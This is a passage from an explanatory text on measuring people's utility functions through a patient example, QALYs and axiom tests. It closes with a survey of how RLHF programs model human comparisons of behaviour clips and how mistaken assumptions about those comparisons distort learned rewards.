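The trade-off method builds each question from the previous answer, so an early mistake distorts the later steps. It also measures utility under risk, but the modeller uses the result in a comparison without risk. In *An Experimental Comparison of Utility Under Risk and Utility Over Time*, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2013) found that utility under risk was more sharply curved than utility over time, and that the two were uncorrelated across people. Omar's answers happen to agree, but a modeller can't assume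 that another patient's will.

| Method | What Omar adjusts | What the modeller assumes | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | The chance of full health | Expected utility over whole health paths | Probability weighting, loss aversion |
| Certainty equivalent | A sure number of years | Expected utility, and an outcome that varies in small steps | Probability weighting, loss aversion |
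| Time trade-off | The length of a healthy life | A known utility for duration, usually a straight line | Curvature, loss aversion, scale compatibility |
| Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off | The better prize in a lottery | The same probability weights in each question | Errors that carry over, scale compatibility |

### When quality-adjusted life years are a utility function

Hospitals and governments often measure the benefit of treatments in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Each year counts as 1 in full health, 0 when dead, and between 0 and 1 in most other states of health. If a year of blindness counts as 0.8, Omar's 25 years of blindness come to 20 QALYs.

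QALYs are his utility function only if he ranks lotteries over health paths by their average number of QALYs. Han Bleichrodt, Wakker and Magnus Johannesson showed in 1997 that two conditions are enough for this when someone satisfies expected utility and stays in one state of health until death. First, all states are equally good when they last no time. Second, he is risk neutral, which means that in any given state he values a gamble over years at its average length. Risk neutrality makes utility a straight line in years for each state, and the first condition makes all the lines start at the same point. The slope of each line is the quality weight of that state.

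Omar isn't risk neutral, since he would trade a 50% chance of 25 healthy years, and otherwise none, for 6.25 years for certain, even though the gamble averages 12.5. He may still satisfy a weaker condition, constant proportional trade-off, which requires him to be willing to give up the same fraction of any lifespan to avoid blindness. If he would accept 20 healthy years in place of 25 blind ones, he should accept 8 in place of 10. If he also has the same attitude to gambles over years in every state of health, and the same attitude to gambles over health at every duration, his utility is a quality weight multiplied by a power of duration.

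People don't always give up the same proportion of their remaining life for better health. In a 1981 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 37 healthy volunteers how much life they would give up to keep their voice if they had cancer of the larynx. The volunteers would give up some of a long life, but almost none would give up any time if they had five years or less to live. Heather Sutherland and colleagues reported in 1982 that people may find a severe state bearable for a short time yet prefer death to years of it. More time in such a state first adds to utility and then subtracts from it, so no fixed utility per year can fit these preferences.

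When health changes during a life, adding up the years also requires separability over time. As with Nadia's two dinners, a coin toss between 20 years of sight and 20 years of blindness must be just as good as a toss that decides which decade Omar spends blind. Bleichrodt and Martin Filko tested the model for changing health in 2008 with questions that didn't depend on expected utility. The QALY model described the group's answers well but individuals' answers less well. That may be enough for a health service that needs an average, but it is a poor reason to assume that Omar's preferences have this form.

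All his answers so far also fit two quite different functions. He may give later years less weight, so that each healthy year adds only the increase in √T and a blind year adds 0.894 of that. Or he may count each blind year as 0.8 of a healthy one, add up his whole life, and value the total by its square root. Only the first function depends on the order of the healthy and blind years. The table gives the number of healthy years that would be as good as each path.

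| Path | If later years count less | If he values the total by its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years blind, then 10 with sight | 17.1 | 18 |
| 10 years with sight, then 10 blind | 18.8 | 18 |

Asking Omar which decade he would rather spend blind would tell the modeller more than another dozen standard gambles.

### An order of diagnosis

When Omar's answers don't fit the model, the modeller should first find out how often he answers the same question differently. To do this, the modeller should repeat some questions after Omar has forgotten his answers, without warning him, because people sometimes vary their answers on purpose when they know a question will return. If he errs at a constant rate q, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2q(1 − q). So if 18% of his repeated answers differ, his error rate is about 10%.

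Errors alone can make him appear to break an axiom. Independence requires him to answer certain pairs of questions alike, but with a 10% error rate he will answer them differently 18% of the time even if his preferences satisfy the axiom. In 20 such pairs, he would give three or four mismatched answers on average, and ten or more only about once in 900 such tests.

This calculation is a little too simple, because people make more errors when two options are nearly equal. The logistic rule is a common way to allow for that:

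P(choosing A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[U(B) − U(A)])

If A is better than B by 1 unit, Omar chooses it 73% of the time. Suppose the modeller then reduces his chance of receiving the option he chooses to a quarter, with immediate death otherwise. The difference in expected utility falls to 0.25, and he chooses A only 56% of the time. He chooses A in the original question and B in the reduced one about 32% of the time, and does the reverse about 15% of the time. His utilities satisfy independence, even though this pattern looks like a systematic violation of it. A safer test is to ask both questions repeatedly and check whether his majority answer differs between them, which it shouldn't under this rule.

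Once the modeller has measured the noise, they should test transitivity first, because no utility function fits a circular ranking. They should test independence next, and the other tests concern particular features of the outcomes.

| Test | Question for Omar | If he fails, change the objects | Or change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Compare three treatments in pairs | Record what he turned down | Compare options pair by pair, as in regret theory |
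| Independence | Halve the chance of both options, with death otherwise | Record what he could have had, or the chance he had | Weight better and worse results differently, as Buchak does |
| Separability over time | Change a year that both paths share | Rank whole paths, or add the past to each year's state | Score improvement and spread as well as the sum |
| Reduction of compound lotteries | Present the same gamble in one stage and in two | Treat the lottery he holds between stages as an outcome | Evaluate each stage separately |
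| Indifference to timing | Offer the same news now or in a year, when he can't use it | Rank temporal lotteries or belief paths | Apply Kreps and Porteus's curve at each date |

The table is useful only if the modeller keeps the questions separate. If a test of independence presents one gamble in a single stage and the other in two, an apparent failure of independence might really be a failure of reduction. If the two stages are a month apart, timing might be the cause. It's also worth showing Omar the conflict before changing the model, in case he corrects an answer, as Savage did.

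If he stands by his answers, the modeller can always make the model fit them by adding detail to its description of the options. Fitting those answers is therefore weak evidence for the new description, which has to predict answers the modeller didn't use in writing it. Suppose Omar, like McNeil's volunteers, won't give up any time when he has five years or less to live, and says he plans to be at his daughter's graduation in four years. If that is his reason, he should refuse to trade five years of blindness for three and a half of sight, but might well accept four and a half. If she can graduate early, he should become willing to accept three and a half. If he refuses all these trades, the graduation was the wrong detail, even though it explained his first answers. A simpler rule, such as "never give up time when little is left", would have predicted better.

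### Values from short stretches of behaviour

All of these questions are about complete outcomes, which are hard to imagine when they last for years. People find it easier to watch two short stretches of behaviour and say which is better. Engineers use such comparisons to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A program infers from the comparisons a reward function, which gives a number to each step, and the system learns to collect as much reward as possible. The sum of the rewards acts as a utility function over paths.

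The program has to assume something about what people were judging. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move and gains 50 at its destination, which is ten moves away by road. The van could instead enter a tunnel that is equally likely to bring it out two moves from the destination or to end the trip in a crash that loses it 50 points. One clip shows the van taking the tunnel and coming out near the destination, and the other shows it driving one move along the road.

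| Clip | What happened: reward so far | What it promises: reward so far plus the best expected from there | How bad the decision was: expected reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, with a lucky exit | −1 | 47 | 42 |
| One move along the road | −1 | 40 | 0 |

Someone who judges only what happened finds the clips equally good. Someone who judges what is likely to follow prefers the tunnel, and someone who judges the quality of the decision prefers the road. Researchers call the first column of scores partial return, the second bootstrapped return and the third regret. A program usually uses the logistic rule to convert the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person will choose one over the other.

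Most systems have assumed that people compare clips by partial return, the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubted this. In one of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit the wall yet, but few people would prefer it. To test the idea, they taught people the rules of a game about driving a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid, and collected 1,812 comparisons from the 50 who understood it well enough. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

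Regret also predicted the comparisons better on answers the researchers had held back. Its loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss, where lower is better. Partial return typically gave a probability of about 54% to the answer a person chose, and regret about 57%. The improvement is real, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. Nothing in the game happened by chance, so good decisions and promising results always coincided. The experiment is therefore evidence that people look beyond what has happened so far, but it can't show whether they judge prospects or decisions.

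When people judge clips by partial return, their answers can also lack information that the program needs. A van that loses 1 point per move should hurry to its destination, but one that gains 1 point per move may do better to drive around forever. People's answers about two equally long clips would be the same in both cases, because adding 2 points to every move changes both partial returns by the same amount. And if people always choose the clip with the better result, their answers give only an ordinal ranking, which isn't enough for the program to work out which risks are worth taking.

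Two 2026 papers try to describe the forward-looking judgement more exactly. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will probably continue and comparing that continuation with the best alternative. *SP3O* objects that the regret model requires people to know how the whole environment works. Its model lies between partial return and regret, and assumes only that people can learn enough from watching the clips to estimate what comes next.

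A judge's estimate may also be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A judge who wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. A program that has the true layout and assumes she judges clips by regret will infer that she values something at the left edge. A program that assumes she judges by bootstrapped return can attribute her choice to a mistaken estimate of what happens next and still infer that she wants the treasure.

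They prove that this separation of goals from beliefs works under two conditions. The judge's preferences over lotteries of endless paths must follow from some reward function, and she must compare short clips as she would compare the futures she expects to follow them. She can be wrong about those futures, as long as she believes that the clip doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. In a simulation with two artificial judges on a 5 × 5 grid, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around, the method recovered the same goal from both, and did so fairly accurately after about 15,000 comparisons per judge. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the judge's estimate of the future then cancels out.

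The method also works if people judge only what happened, because the program can set the estimated value of the future to zero everywhere. All three methods fail if people judge decisions by regret and hold false beliefs about the environment, so a modeller still needs to know which kind of judgement people are making.

A wrong assumption about how people judge their options can lead a program to misread what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she only wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. They prove that if people judge single steps by expected future reward, and the program assumes they judge by partial return, it will learn the expected future reward of each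 state as though it were the reward for the state itself.

Mixing the two even slightly can be disastrous. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 20 points, but requires an average wait of 100 steps followed by one unpleasant step worth −1. Repeating the cycle earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the program records the unpleasant step as +1 because it leads to the goal, the cycle appears to earn 0.21 per step, while staying at the unpleasant step appears to earn 1. The system will stay there forever and earn −1 per step, the worst possible result. Confusing regret with reward, the error examined in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), does not always do such harm. Marklund and Van Roy prove that it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when the judge understands the environment correctly.

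A modeller can try to influence how people judge instead of guessing it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some participants each clip's partial return and others its regret, without telling them to use the figure. Each group's choices moved towards the figure it saw. Training people to use one of the two scores also worked within the same game, but only the training in partial return carried over to a new game, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect in some settings. None of this changed the rewards participants had learned, so the same values can produce different comparisons depending on how the modeller asks.

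People's answers also depend on their beliefs about who will act on them. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to help improve a self-driving car by comparing clips of faster and more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis kept only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

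Someone may therefore prefer the slower clip because she values safety, or only because she doesn't trust the car. A modeller could separate these explanations by showing her representative footage of how the car drives now, asking what she expects it to do next, and then repeating the comparison.
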